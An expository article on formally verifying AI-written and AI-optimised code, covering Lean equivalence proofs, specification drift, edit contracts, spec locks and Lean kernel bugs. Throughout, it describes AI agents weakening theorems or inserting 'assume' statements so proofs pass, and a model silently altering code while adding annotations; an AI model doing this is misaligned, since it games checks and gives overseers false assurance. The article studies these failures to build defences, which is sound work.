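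In their alternative, *agentic verified optimization*, an agent has to deliver a faster function *f′* together with a Lean proof that *f* = *f′*. The agent can work on both together, for example by changing the code to make the proof easier. It can also see typical inputs without any risk to correctness, because the proof covers every input. If *f′* were only tested, the agent could store the right answers for those inputs and return nonsense for others.

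The proof is useful only if it concerns the original function, so Ye and colleagues check each submission in a fresh copy of the project. The old code must remain byte-for-byte the same. The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms, and the agent may not attach different executable code to the function in the proof. Lean's kernel must check every step. The result still depends on the compiler and the software that runs the program being correct.

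The first experiment used the reference programs for all 189 tasks in VERINA, the set of small Lean tasks that Mandiga and Li also used. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, produced faster, proved versions of 156 of them. One original function finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list; for [3, 1, 2, 5], that is 1, 2, 5. It considers both taking and skipping each element, so the work can double with every element added. The agent's version works backwards through the list and records in a table the best length starting at each position. It visits a number of table entries that grows with the square of the list's length, and ran more than 4,000 times as fast as the original on the test inputs. The hard part of the proof was showing that each table look-up gives the same answer as the original search, whatever element came before.

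Most gains were much smaller. The median speedup was 12% if the 33 functions without an improvement are counted as unchanged, and 38 functions became more than twice as fast. But the results show that agents can prove equivalence even when they replace the algorithm, which Felsing and colleagues' automatic method probably couldn't do.

Few complete applications exist in Lean, so the team built AQUEDUCT, a system of agents that rewrites C, C++, Go and Rust programs in Lean. Three agents write competing versions, and others look for inputs that make these versions behave differently from the original or from one another. Further agents repair the best version. In 17 of the applications produced this way, Codex produced 92 proved rewrites, all faster than the Lean functions they replaced. One of these functions removed duplicate titles by searching its whole output before adding each entry.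 The new version goes through the list once, backwards, and the proof confirms that it still keeps the last entry with each title.

| Comparison | Faster | Average speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten functions and earlier Lean functions | 92 of 92 | 1.86 |
| Whole applications before and after the rewrites | 47 of 51 scenarios | 1.12 |
| Optimised Lean applications and the original programs | 3 of 51 scenarios | 0.15 |

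The averages are geometric means. Whole applications gained less than individual functions because they spend much of their time in code that the agents did not rewrite. Even after optimisation, the applications typically ran at about a seventh of the speed of the original C, C++, Go or Rust programs.

The equality proofs show that the optimised Lean version behaves like the first Lean version, so it keeps any faults that the translation introduced. They don't show that either version behaves like the original program, because AQUEDUCT checks its translations only by testing. Across 40 projects, its translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for translations by a single agent. Its translation of the archiving program 7zip passed 62.7%.

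Ye and colleagues excluded functions that read files, use the network or call code in other languages, because Lean does not define what those operations do. They suggest modelling such a program as an ordinary function that receives the outside world's responses and returns its next requests. For Rust, they suggest translating both versions of a function into Lean with an existing tool and proving the translations equal. The faster Rust code would then run at full speed, but people would have to trust the translation tool.

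### Proving a translation

Translation from one language to another can also come with a proof if both languages have precise mathematical definitions. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a translation from Rocq to Lean of 1,276 statements (definitions and theorems without their proofs) from the textbook *Logical Foundations*. Nobody wrote a specification for each statement. A program called rocq-dove derives one from the Rocq source, and the process then has four further steps:

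1. An agent translates the source into Lean.
2. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
3. The agent proves in Rocq that the converted version is equivalent to the source.
4. A grading program checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the derived specification and that it adds no unsupported assumptions.

rocq-dove treats two data types as equivalent if there is a pair of conversions between them that undo each other, as in PUMPKIN Pi. For theorems, it also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. Without this requirement, any two true theorems would be equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct".

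Agents completed 1,237 of the translations (97%) without help. People solved six of the hardest in about 15 hours, and agents then finished the other 33. The statements take up about 6,000 lines of Rocq, and the equivalence proofs about 215,000. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed two and a half years to write those proofs, based on productivity in older projects rather than a trial. The translated material also came from a textbook, which is much tidier than most software. People can review one specification generator and then use it for any number of translations. Similar generators should be possible for optimisation and refactoring, where the new code must also preserve what the old code does.

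### Changes that are supposed to alter behaviour

Bug fixes and new features deliberately change what a program does. In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) point out that requiring equal results everywhere would reject a bug fix because it removes the bug. Fixes still need checking, and the paper cites a study of major operating systems in which 15–24% of the fixes made after release were wrong.

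Strichman and Godlin originally proposed that a person look at each counterexample and decide whether it shows a bug or an intended change. Because a single edit can produce an enormous number of counterexamples, they planned to let users describe the permitted changes in advance. Later work offers several ways to do this.

*Conditional equivalence* requires the two versions to agree only in certain cases. When a programmer adds an optional feature, Godlin and Strichman suggest proving that nothing changes while the feature is off. Change B passes this test because with a fee of 0 it behaves exactly like the original guard. The proof covers users who pay no fee, but it is not evidence that the guard is safe for anyone else.

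For bug fixes, Charalambous and colleagues require the new version to agree with the old one wherever the old one was already correct. On the eight-bit machine, the original guard approved a request for 200 because the total wrapped round. A programmer could fix this by testing `a <= limit - spent` instead, because the subtraction cannot wrap round while `spent` ≤ `limit`. The new test agrees with the old one whenever the old addition did not wrap round, and may differ when it did.

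A *relational specification* describes how the results should differ. The corrected version of change B should treat a purchase of `a` with a fee exactly as the original guard would treat a purchase of `a + fee`:

`new_approve(a, fee) = old_approve(a + fee)`

The corrected code satisfies this for all values. The faulty code does not. When `spent` is 90 and `limit` is 100, it approves an amount of 10 with a fee of 1, whereas the original guard rejects a purchase of 11. The relation also preserves the old guarantee, because the original proof holds for purchases of any size, including `a + fee`, so the corrected guard can never let spending exceed the limit.

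*Differential assertion checking* needs no description of the intended change. It looks for an input on which the old version passes all its checks and the new version fails one. SymDiff can do this. Sayedoff and Strichman describe it as a Microsoft tool that translates both programs into a common language for verification. Suppose both guards end with the check `spent <= limit`. The faulty version of change B fails where the original passes, so the tool reports it. The corrected version never fails where the original passes, so the tool can accept it even though its results differ from the original's.

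Differential assertion checking shows only that the new version is no worse than the old one, because it doesn't report failures that they share. But if an earlier proof shows that the old version never fails, the new version never fails either. The technique can therefore show that a verified safety property still holds after changes that an equivalence check would reject.

A function can also change in ways that do not matter to the code that uses it. In an example from Charalambous and colleagues, `shrink` should reduce the width and height of a box by 2, but the old version reduces only the width. Another function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` and reads only the width. Fixing the bug makes the two versions of `shrink` behave differently but cannot affect `usable_width`.

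To prove that the new `shrink` behaves like the old one for its caller `usable_width`, a language model first proposes a contract for the old code, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2". A verifier checks that the old code satisfies the contract, and then that the new code agrees with the contract on everything `usable_width` reads. The verifier rejects a false contract, and a contract that is too vague makes the comparison fail rather than hiding a real difference. On a public set of paired C programs, the method never declared two different programs equivalent in the cases it decided, and it found nine pairs that the set had wrongly labelled as equivalent. It does not detect a new version that never finishes. The proof covers only `usable_width`, so a function that reads the height would need its own check.

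All these replies require somebody to decide which differences are acceptable. Ye and colleagues warn that any requirement weaker than equality is a partial specification, and that a loose one could let an agent drop behaviour that other code relies on. Full equality avoids this risk and also protects behaviour that nobody thought to specify. For example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about the xv6 kernel would also hold for a kernel that never printed anything, but that kernel would not be reactively equivalent to theirs.

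Full equality also preserves the old version's mistakes. If an agent had optimised the faulty FrodoKEM routine and proved the result equal to the original, the faster version would have packed the bits wrongly too. Comparing versions also cannot reveal the specification drift in Change C, which lets the agent reserve purchases for later, because the old version never had to deal with reservations. The change leaves `approve` as it was, so the old and new versions of that function are trivially equivalent, even though the agent can now commit the owner to more than the limit.

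## Keeping the specification right while the code changes

Neither the old proof nor a comparison of versions reveals the specification drift in change C. A specification can drift away from what people need in four ways:

1. Someone weakens the statement so that a proof passes, as an agent could do after change B by replacing `spent ≤ limit` with `spent ≤ limit + 1000`.
2. New code falls outside the statement, as reservations did in change C.
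3. The model of the environment goes stale. The guard's proof assumes that it handles one request at a time. Suppose the owner later runs several agents at once. With `spent` at 90 and `limit` at 100, two agents can both read 90, both pass the test for a purchase of 10 and both store 100. The owner has now paid 110, although `spent` ≤ `limit` is still true.
4. People's requirements change. An owner who set a limit of 1,200 for the year may later want to spend at most 100 a month. Nobody has edited anything, and the guard still allows a purchase of 1,200 in January.

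The proof checker accepts the proof in all four cases. The first kind of drift changes the text of the specification or the definitions behind it. The other three leave that text the same, so somebody has to notice that the code, its surroundings or what people want has changed.

### A drifted proof about two water tanks

In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe how a series of reasonable-looking edits changed what their project proved. The project concerned a controller for two connected water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the controller adjusts the pump at regular intervals. The controller had to meet four requirements: neither tank overflows, the lower tank's level settles within a set time after its target changes, the level then stays near the target, and the system behaves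 acceptably for enough of the time.

The team began with nine Isabelle files, which contained the definitions, the main theorems and ten unfinished proofs. ChatGPT proposed proofs, Isabelle checked them, and a developer chose which version to continue from. The project eventually had 16 files with no unfinished proofs and no added axioms, and Isabelle accepted all of them. The team then looked up the 100 named definitions and theorems of the original outline and found that 16 had changed materially. The most serious change was to the main theorem:

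```
Original:  IF   the parameters and the run are valid
           THEN safety, settling, tracking and availability hold

Drifted:   IF   the parameters are valid, and
                settling, tracking and availability hold
           THEN safety, settling, tracking and availability hold
```

The drifted theorem proves only safety because it assumes the other three requirements, but it was still exported under a name that implied end-to-end assurance. Another edit changed `<` to `≤` in the definition of a safe water level, so a tank filled exactly to capacity counted as safe, with no margin for disturbances or measurement errors. Some of the 16 changes were improvements, including four that defined terms the outline had left undefined or refined how it expressed them.

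To recover, the team returned to the nine-file structure and redid the ten proofs using CAPRI, the repair tool from the experiments described earlier. CAPRI accepts a change only if Isabelle builds the project and a separate program confirms that the edits stay within an *edit contract*. A typical contract allows edits to one proof but not to the theorem's statement, its assumptions, any definition or any other file. When a proof needed more than that, a developer first had to approve a wider contract. The last of the ten proofs required changes to four files.

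The team found the 16 changes by comparing against the outline, relying partly on its own judgement. CAPRI's automatic check has caught smaller cases, namely a theorem the team deliberately weakened as a test and the six forbidden edits in the earlier repair experiments. The check compares text, so it cannot determine whether a new definition inside a permitted region has the right meaning.

All ten proofs now pass, and the main theorem no longer assumes the three requirements outright. But it assumes that a run meets a detailed definition, which includes clauses about safety and tracking, and nobody has yet proved that the controller produces only such runs. The team recorded this missing proof as a separate open obligation.

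### Checks on a proposed change

A project can lock the statements that people care about. A program stores a *hash* of each statement, a short code computed from its text, and rejects any change that makes a statement's hash differ from the stored one. Locking only the theorem is not enough, because an agent could change the definitions it uses. If the guard's theorem were `within_limit(spent, limit)`, an agent could leave that line alone and redefine `within_limit` to be always true.

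*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) closes this loophole with a lock that covers every definition a contract depends on, including those in libraries. In the paper's workflow, Claude Code turns published algorithms into Dafny programs and proves them correct. A person approves each contract at the start and must confirm any later edit to it. Other guardrails ensure that the agent leaves the program itself unchanged and adds only *ghost code*, which helps the verifier but never runs.

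The guardrails also forbid axioms and `assume` statements, which make Dafny accept a fact without proof. After change B, for instance, adding `assume spent + a + fee <= limit` would make the faulty guard verify. In Isabelle and Lean, `sorry` similarly stands in for a missing proof. Searching for these words is easy, but it would not have caught the problem with the water tanks, because the drifted version contained none of them.

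Wesselink and colleagues used the workflow to verify 37 algorithms, but they don't say how many edits the guardrails rejected. They report seven proofs that kept failing after the agent had tried every technique for helping the solver. A tool that runs the program on random inputs then showed that all seven claims were false. The guardrails' only role here was to prevent the agent from hiding these errors behind an assumption.

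Human approval of a specification is only as reliable as the reviewer's reading of it. Wesselink and colleagues warn that a reviewer can miss errors, which may compromise the whole verification. In one of their larger cases, an algorithm for pairing the points of a network, the agent wrote the contract while the person only chose the problem and monitored progress.

A different check protects the code while an agent works on the proof. Models often rewrite a whole file to add annotations such as loop invariants, and they sometimes alter the program too. In an example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a model changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, so any proof would have been about a different program. DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the new file, and rejects the file unless what remains is identical to the original code. Cruder ways of removing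 annotations had left 70 of the 782 programs in a public benchmark unable to compile, and Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 with their tool.

This comparison suits changes that should affect only the proof. An agent that adds a feature has to change the code, so a project would need to settle the new code first, then freeze it while the agent completes the proof.

Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that can be detected from this list. Lean can evaluate an expression either from its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two disagreed for one text-handling function. For a one-byte piece of text at an enormously distant position, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the entire original string. Together, these results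 prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof needs an extra axiom that the compiled code is right, and that axiom appears in the list. An automatic check can reject every proof that uses more than Lean's three standard axioms.

When people have to change a specification, a prover can help them judge the edit. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two contracts for the same function by trying to prove that one implies the other. A project could apply the same test to the old and new versions of a specification. If the old version guarantees `spent ≤ limit`, changing it to `spent + pending ≤ limit` keeps that guarantee, because `pending` is never negative. Changing it to `spent ≤ limit + 1000` does not, so a person should look at that edit. The new contract must also accept every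 input that the old one accepted. Otherwise an agent could keep the guarantee but exclude the difficult inputs.

### Testing a specification

All these checks preserve a specification that somebody has already judged to be right. To find out whether it is, people can test it, for instance by planting faults in the program. If the faulty program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. Suppose someone deletes the line `spent = spent + a` from the original guard:

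```
approve(a):
    if spent + a <= limit:
        return yes
    return no
```

The guard now approves purchases without recording them. With a limit of 100, it would approve a purchase of 100 any number of times. But `spent` stays at 0, so the safety property still holds and the proof still passes. The planted fault shows that the specification must also require `approve` to add the amount to `spent` whenever it returns yes.

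Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this method in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of small fault, and applied it to 794 Dafny programs. They examined 284 of the faulty versions that still verified and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. One of their examples is a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required every returned element to be in both lists but didn't require every shared element to be returned, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. People have to inspect the surviving faults because some, such as replacing `a + b` with `b + a`, don't change what the program does.

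Running the two versions can settle many of these cases. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification *weak* if two programs both satisfy it but give different results for the same input. Their tool looks for such a program and input, which anyone can check. In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the whole function with `result := 0`, which also verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original answer is 462 and the new one is 0.

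Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. Many of these came from a dataset that deliberately includes weak examples, so the share is a poor guide to ordinary projects. The labelling errors are more informative. In that dataset's single-method files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In a second dataset, which people labelled, 19 specifications labelled strong were also weak.

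Such gaps also occur in serious systems. Silva and colleagues describe one in IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require each request to take effect only once. When researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

A weak specification can be acceptable. The guard's safety property is weak because it permits a guard that refuses every purchase, but an owner who only wants protection from overspending may accept that. A strong specification can still be wrong if it permits only one behaviour and nobody wants that behaviour.

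A specification can also be *vacuous*, which means that its assumptions can never hold or its guarantee is always true. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a language model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption can never hold and the false step becomes provable.

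Wang and colleagues test for this in VerusEval by asking the verifier to prove that the assumptions are contradictory or that the guarantee always holds. If the verifier proves neither, the specification may still be unsound, because the solver may have stopped without finding a proof. An example that satisfies the assumptions is better evidence. For the guard, a state with `spent` at 0 and `limit` at 100 shows that the assumptions can be true. These tests would probably not have exposed the drifted water-tank theorem, because a controller can meet the three requirements the theorem assumes.

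Another method is to write the specification twice, independently, and compare the two versions. VerusEval compares contracts written by language models with reference contracts for the same tasks. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

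Wang and colleagues evaluated 13,716 generated programs with contracts. Only 42.3% of those the verifier accepted also passed the tests for vacuity, the tests on example inputs and outputs, and the comparison with the reference. The true share of good contracts is probably higher, because a comparison also fails when the solver cannot find a proof, and some references were faulty. The team examined 61 suspicious references and judged that 36 probably contained defects. After one reference was repaired, 10 of the 11 contracts that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to it. Comparing two versions of a contract is therefore useful even when neither is reliable, because each disagreement shows a person where to look.

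The second version should come from the requirements, not the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. When a verifier wrongly accepted one of these programs, the model had more often been misled by the faulty code than merely written too weak a specification. For GPT-5.5, the faulty code was the cause in 82% of such cases. Asking another model to review the specification helps only partly. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex accepted 49 of 191 specifications that had failed at least one concrete test case.

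### A specification in ordinary language

People who cannot read formal specifications may find a description in ordinary language easier to keep up to date. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF, a system that maintains such a description next to the code. Each function has an entry with fixed fields, such as its purpose, its inputs and outputs, the data it changes and the functions it calls. When somebody requests a change, a language model finds the affected entries and proposes new wording. After an engineer approves the wording, the model edits the code to match.

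To test whether the description is complete, a model rebuilds the program from it without seeing the original code. The system then runs the original program's tests on the rebuilt version and uses the failures to guide repairs. The table shows the share of tests that passed for three well-known Python projects.

| Project | First attempt | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 84.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
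| Seaborn | 83.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| pytest | 0% | 91.2% | 96.8% |

This is a test of equivalence, though Zhang and colleagues call it a proof. It shows that a model could use the description, with some help from failed tests, to write a program that behaves like the original in the tested cases. The two programs could still differ on other inputs, and the original could itself be incorrect. The three projects are also so popular that the model may have filled gaps in the description from memory.

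After many updates, the description and the code may diverge. PROOF can measure this drift by writing a fresh description from the current code, rebuilding the program from each description and comparing the test results. If the program rebuilt from the fresh description passed 99% of the tests and the one rebuilt from the maintained description passed 92%, the drift would be 7 percentage points. The published experiments cover only the initial rebuild, so it is unknown how quickly drift grows or how well this method detects it.

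Rewriting an outdated description to match the code also carries over the code's mistakes. After change B, a new description of the guard would accurately state that it tests the amount without the fee and then adds both the amount and the fee to `spent`. The owner could still overspend, and the description would help only if a person read it and noticed the problem.

### Faults outside the proved part

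According to kirancodes.me, one of the main theorems about lean-zip, the compression library that agents wrote, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. On its own, this theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. It also covers only data that the library compressed, not files from strangers.

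In the bug hunt described earlier (kirancodes.me), the Claude agent was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up early on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours and found two bugs. A 156-byte archive file with a false size in its header could trigger either one. In the first, the header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far longer. In the second, the header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashes trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual file.

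A project can find unproved parts, such as the archive reader that contained the second bug, by automatically listing the functions that no theorem covers. It could also require an explanation whenever a change adds such a function. More theorems about lean-zip would have prevented the first bug only if they had also covered Lean's runtime.

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture came from a bug in how Lean's kernel handles data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. For these types, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. According to de Moura, parameters not mentioned in the type's fields disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could hide an invalid expression in such a parameter and use it to prove anything. An ordinary proof could not trigger the bug by accident, because Lean's front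 end catches the invalid expression. Triggering it required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

A Lean (2026) release note of 28 July warned that the exploit worked even with the tool that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. Another Lean (2026) note, from six days earlier, describes a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher at OpenAI then found several more using a security-focused AI system, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of the bugs that researcher found. But lean4lean, another alternative checker, also had the Collatz bug, because its developers copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A second checker adds much less protection if it shares code or ideas with the first.

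An advisory on Openwall (2026), a security site, recommended that organisations re-check their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. A project that has kept its proofs can do this mechanically, without rethinking any theorem. A mistake in a specification is harder to fix, because rerunning the proofs doesn't reveal it.

### Which properties are easy to keep right

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Before anyone can verify a queue that several programs share, for example, people have to decide which guarantees matter, which operations can be interrupted and what happens when memory runs out. AI models often get such details wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd uses Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent,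 it essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the researchers' benchmark, the leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real system.

Some statements are also too long for anyone to review with confidence. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Lean's standard mathematical library. A complete specification of a large program could be just as hard to read and would change with every feature.

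The opposing view is that many of the most valuable guarantees don't require a complete specification. "This program never reads or writes outside its own memory" is short, applies to almost any program and stays the same when programmers add features. Agents can freely rewrite the invariants and intermediate theorems behind such a property, because the checker confirms that the property still follows from them. People have to review only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The bug hunt in lean-zip supports this view, since it found no memory errors in the library's own code.

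But a short statement can still be hard to get right. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines, and the change to the safe water level replaced a single symbol. A statement's length matters less than whether its words keep their meaning as the program changes and whether it covers new code automatically.

| Property | What its meaning depends on | Does it survive new features? |
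|---|---|---|
| No memory errors on any input | The programming language and the hardware | Yes |
| One program cannot read another's data | The boundary between them and the channels it covers | Yes, unless a new feature crosses the boundary |
| Decompression restores the original data | The two functions | Yes, for data the library has compressed |
| The agent never overspends | What counts as spending | Only if the definition covers every new kind of purchase |
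| The water level settles in time | A physical model of the tanks and the pump | Only while the model still fits the equipment |
| The program does everything it should | All of its features | No, each new feature needs its own specification |

The second view is right about the first three properties, and the argument of Tolmach and Klaus applies fully to the last two. The spending limit lies in between, and the program's design can make its specification easier to keep right. The original guard's property concerns a variable, and new code can commit money without touching that variable. The owner could instead give the card details only to one function, `commit(a)`, and require that the total it approves never exceeds the limit. An operation such as `reserve` would then have to call `commit` before it could promise money from that card, so the same requirement would cover it. If the owner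 later gave the agent a second card, however, the property would remain true but would no longer limit the agent's total spending.

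## What agents can prove about one fixed version of a program

A correct specification protects a new version only if somebody proves that the new version satisfies it. Proof repair and regression verification build on the old proof, but a project could instead have agents prove each version from scratch. This was infeasible when verifying one kernel took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects that much cheaper proofs will let people verify far more software, and he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handcrafted code with "artisanal bugs". In 2026, agents produced very large proofs in weeks or months, though each proof covers a single version of a program.

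### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest of these results comes from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from *fuzzing*, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google runs a service called OSS-Fuzz that does this continuously for open-source software. It relies on small test programs, called fuzz targets, which pass each input to some part of a library. A fuzz target for the spending guard could look like this:

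```
test(data):
    spent = 0
    limit = 100
    for each number a in data:
        approve(a)
        assert spent <= limit
```

The `assert` line stops the program with an error if `spent` exceeds `limit`. A fuzzer might try millions of purchase lists without finding an error, but all other lists would remain untested. The expected outcome, no crashes and no failed assertions, makes sense for every possible input, so it can also serve as a specification.

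EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 fuzz targets, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. It reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Software converted the fuzz tests into specifications, so nobody had to write a formal description of what each library should do.

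The property is weak, though. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless the fuzz target contained an assertion about the picture. Even so, the attempts to prove it exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also wrote patches for bugs it found, so some of the theorems hold only for the patched code. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 is therefore the number of successes, not a success rate.

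The theorems also depend on a model of the computer, which describes a RISC-V processor (an open processor design), the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs as a single thread with all its libraries built in. The model doesn't cover faults caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on how to specify such environments for verification by agents, builds on the same effort. It thanks Anthropic and Theorem for publishing the proofs and offers its own test set-ups as open challenges.

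Claude proved stronger properties of two other programs. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs. OpenNET reports that these differences were known edge cases.

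### A proof about a binary covers only that binary

A compiler translates source code into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions. Most verification projects prove theorems about the source code and then have to assume the compiler is correct. Anthropic and Theorem proved theorems about the binary itself, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the result. Working on the binary also let them verify existing C libraries without rewriting them in a language designed for proofs.

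But the theorem covers only one particular sequence of bytes. If a library's developers fix a spelling mistake in an error message and recompile it, they get a different binary, which the theorem does not cover. The same can happen if nobody edits the code but a newer compiler translates it differently. Most people also run these libraries on processors of another design, which need different binaries. The bugs that Claude found in the source code matter on every processor, but the guarantee applies only to the original binary.

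The specification carries over to a new release much more easily than the proof does. Developers keep the fuzz target in the project and compile it with each version, so a program can generate the formal property for the new binary as it did for the old one, and an agent only has to supply a new proof. But anyone who deletes the line `assert spent <= limit` from the guard's fuzz target also removes that condition from the next theorem, without touching any file that looks like a specification. A project that relies on such theorems should protect its fuzz targets as carefully as its formal statements.

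*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) deals with source code instead. liblzma is a widely used compression library, and in 2024 an attacker inserted a backdoor into builds of it. Over 1,595 sessions, agents helped prove 22 theorems in Rocq about parts of the decoder. Each theorem shows that a function uses memory safely and, if it finishes, returns what a mathematical model of the decoder prescribes. People controlled the models and specifications, and agents updated the proofs to match approved changes. The work exposed a case, involving empty input, in which the C language does not define the program's behavior.

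A theorem about the C code would still hold after a change of compiler, but it would not protect anyone from a backdoor added during the build, because the attacker's code isn't in the verified source. A theorem about a binary at least covers one exact file, and users can check whether they have it.

### The xv6 kernel

The fuzz targets are single-threaded, whereas in an operating system kernel several processors run the same code at once, devices write to memory on their own, and the power can fail at any moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the xv6 kernel covers all three conditions on a model with eight processor cores. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post, so the two results are not entirely independent.

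The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, for example because memory has run out. The theorem also covers restarts, so if the user stores a word in a file and switches the machine off and on, a command that reads the file must print the word. The theorem doesn't specify the output after some commands, such as one that overwrites the shell, but the kernel must still maintain its invariants. The statement is fairly short, but a kernel can satisfy it only by handling memory, files and interrupts correctly.

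The proof uses *concurrent separation logic*, a way of reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. In the spending guard, a lock can stop two agents from both spending the same remaining money:

```
approve(a):
    acquire(lock)
    ok = (spent + a <= limit)
    if ok:
        spent = spent + a
    release(lock)
    return ok
```

In concurrent separation logic, a proof may mention a variable only while it *owns* that variable, and two parts of the program can never own it at once. The proof of the new guard goes as follows:

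1. While the lock is free, the lock owns `spent`, together with the fact that `spent` ≤ `limit`.
2. `acquire` passes both to the caller. No other part of the program can now read or change `spent`.
3. The proof can therefore treat the next three lines as if nothing else were running. This holds even though adding `a` takes several machine instructions and another core could be active between them.
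4. `release` returns `spent` to the lock. Before calling it, the caller must prove again that `spent` ≤ `limit`.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, includes a general theorem that combines such separate proofs into one about the whole system. The combined proof covers every order in which the cores, devices and interrupts could act, without anyone having to check each one.

Contracts limit the effects of later changes here too, but a contract for machine code can depend on the compiler. In a simplified example from the paper, the contract of `acquire` lists two registers (small storage cells in the processor) that the compiled code overwrites. If a newer compiler chose a different register, the contract would have to change even if nobody had edited the kernel, and the proofs of functions that use the lock might have to change too.

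The agents needed far more guidance than a fuzz target provides. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the plan in detail and took a large part in designing the layers, abstractions and intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. The 102 days include building the framework from scratch. The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. It also uncovered one bug in the standard formal model of RISC-V and one in a tool that translates that model for Lean. Apart from bug fixes and a few minor changes, the verified kernel is the ordinary teaching version, which was not designed for verification.

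The xv6 proof is 27 times as long as the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, which has about 60,000 lines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists that theorem among the landmarks of proof assistants. But the xv6 proof leaves out some important properties. It does not show that one program cannot read another's data, which people have proved for seL4, or that every program eventually makes progress. It also assumes that processors reorder their memory accesses only in certain ways.

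### From single functions to whole repositories

Agents now have little difficulty with short, self-contained tasks. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave Claude Code the problems in CLEVER, a collection of small programming tasks in Lean. Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of them, although only 81.3% passed CLEVER's own formal comparison.

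Progress has been quick. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to use F\* to verify algorithms from a standard textbook. The researchers first trained models on more than a million lines of F\* code and proofs, but the models were too weak and they set the project aside. They later used AI to build eight verified libraries with about 10,000 lines of code and proofs, and returned to the textbook after stronger general models came out.

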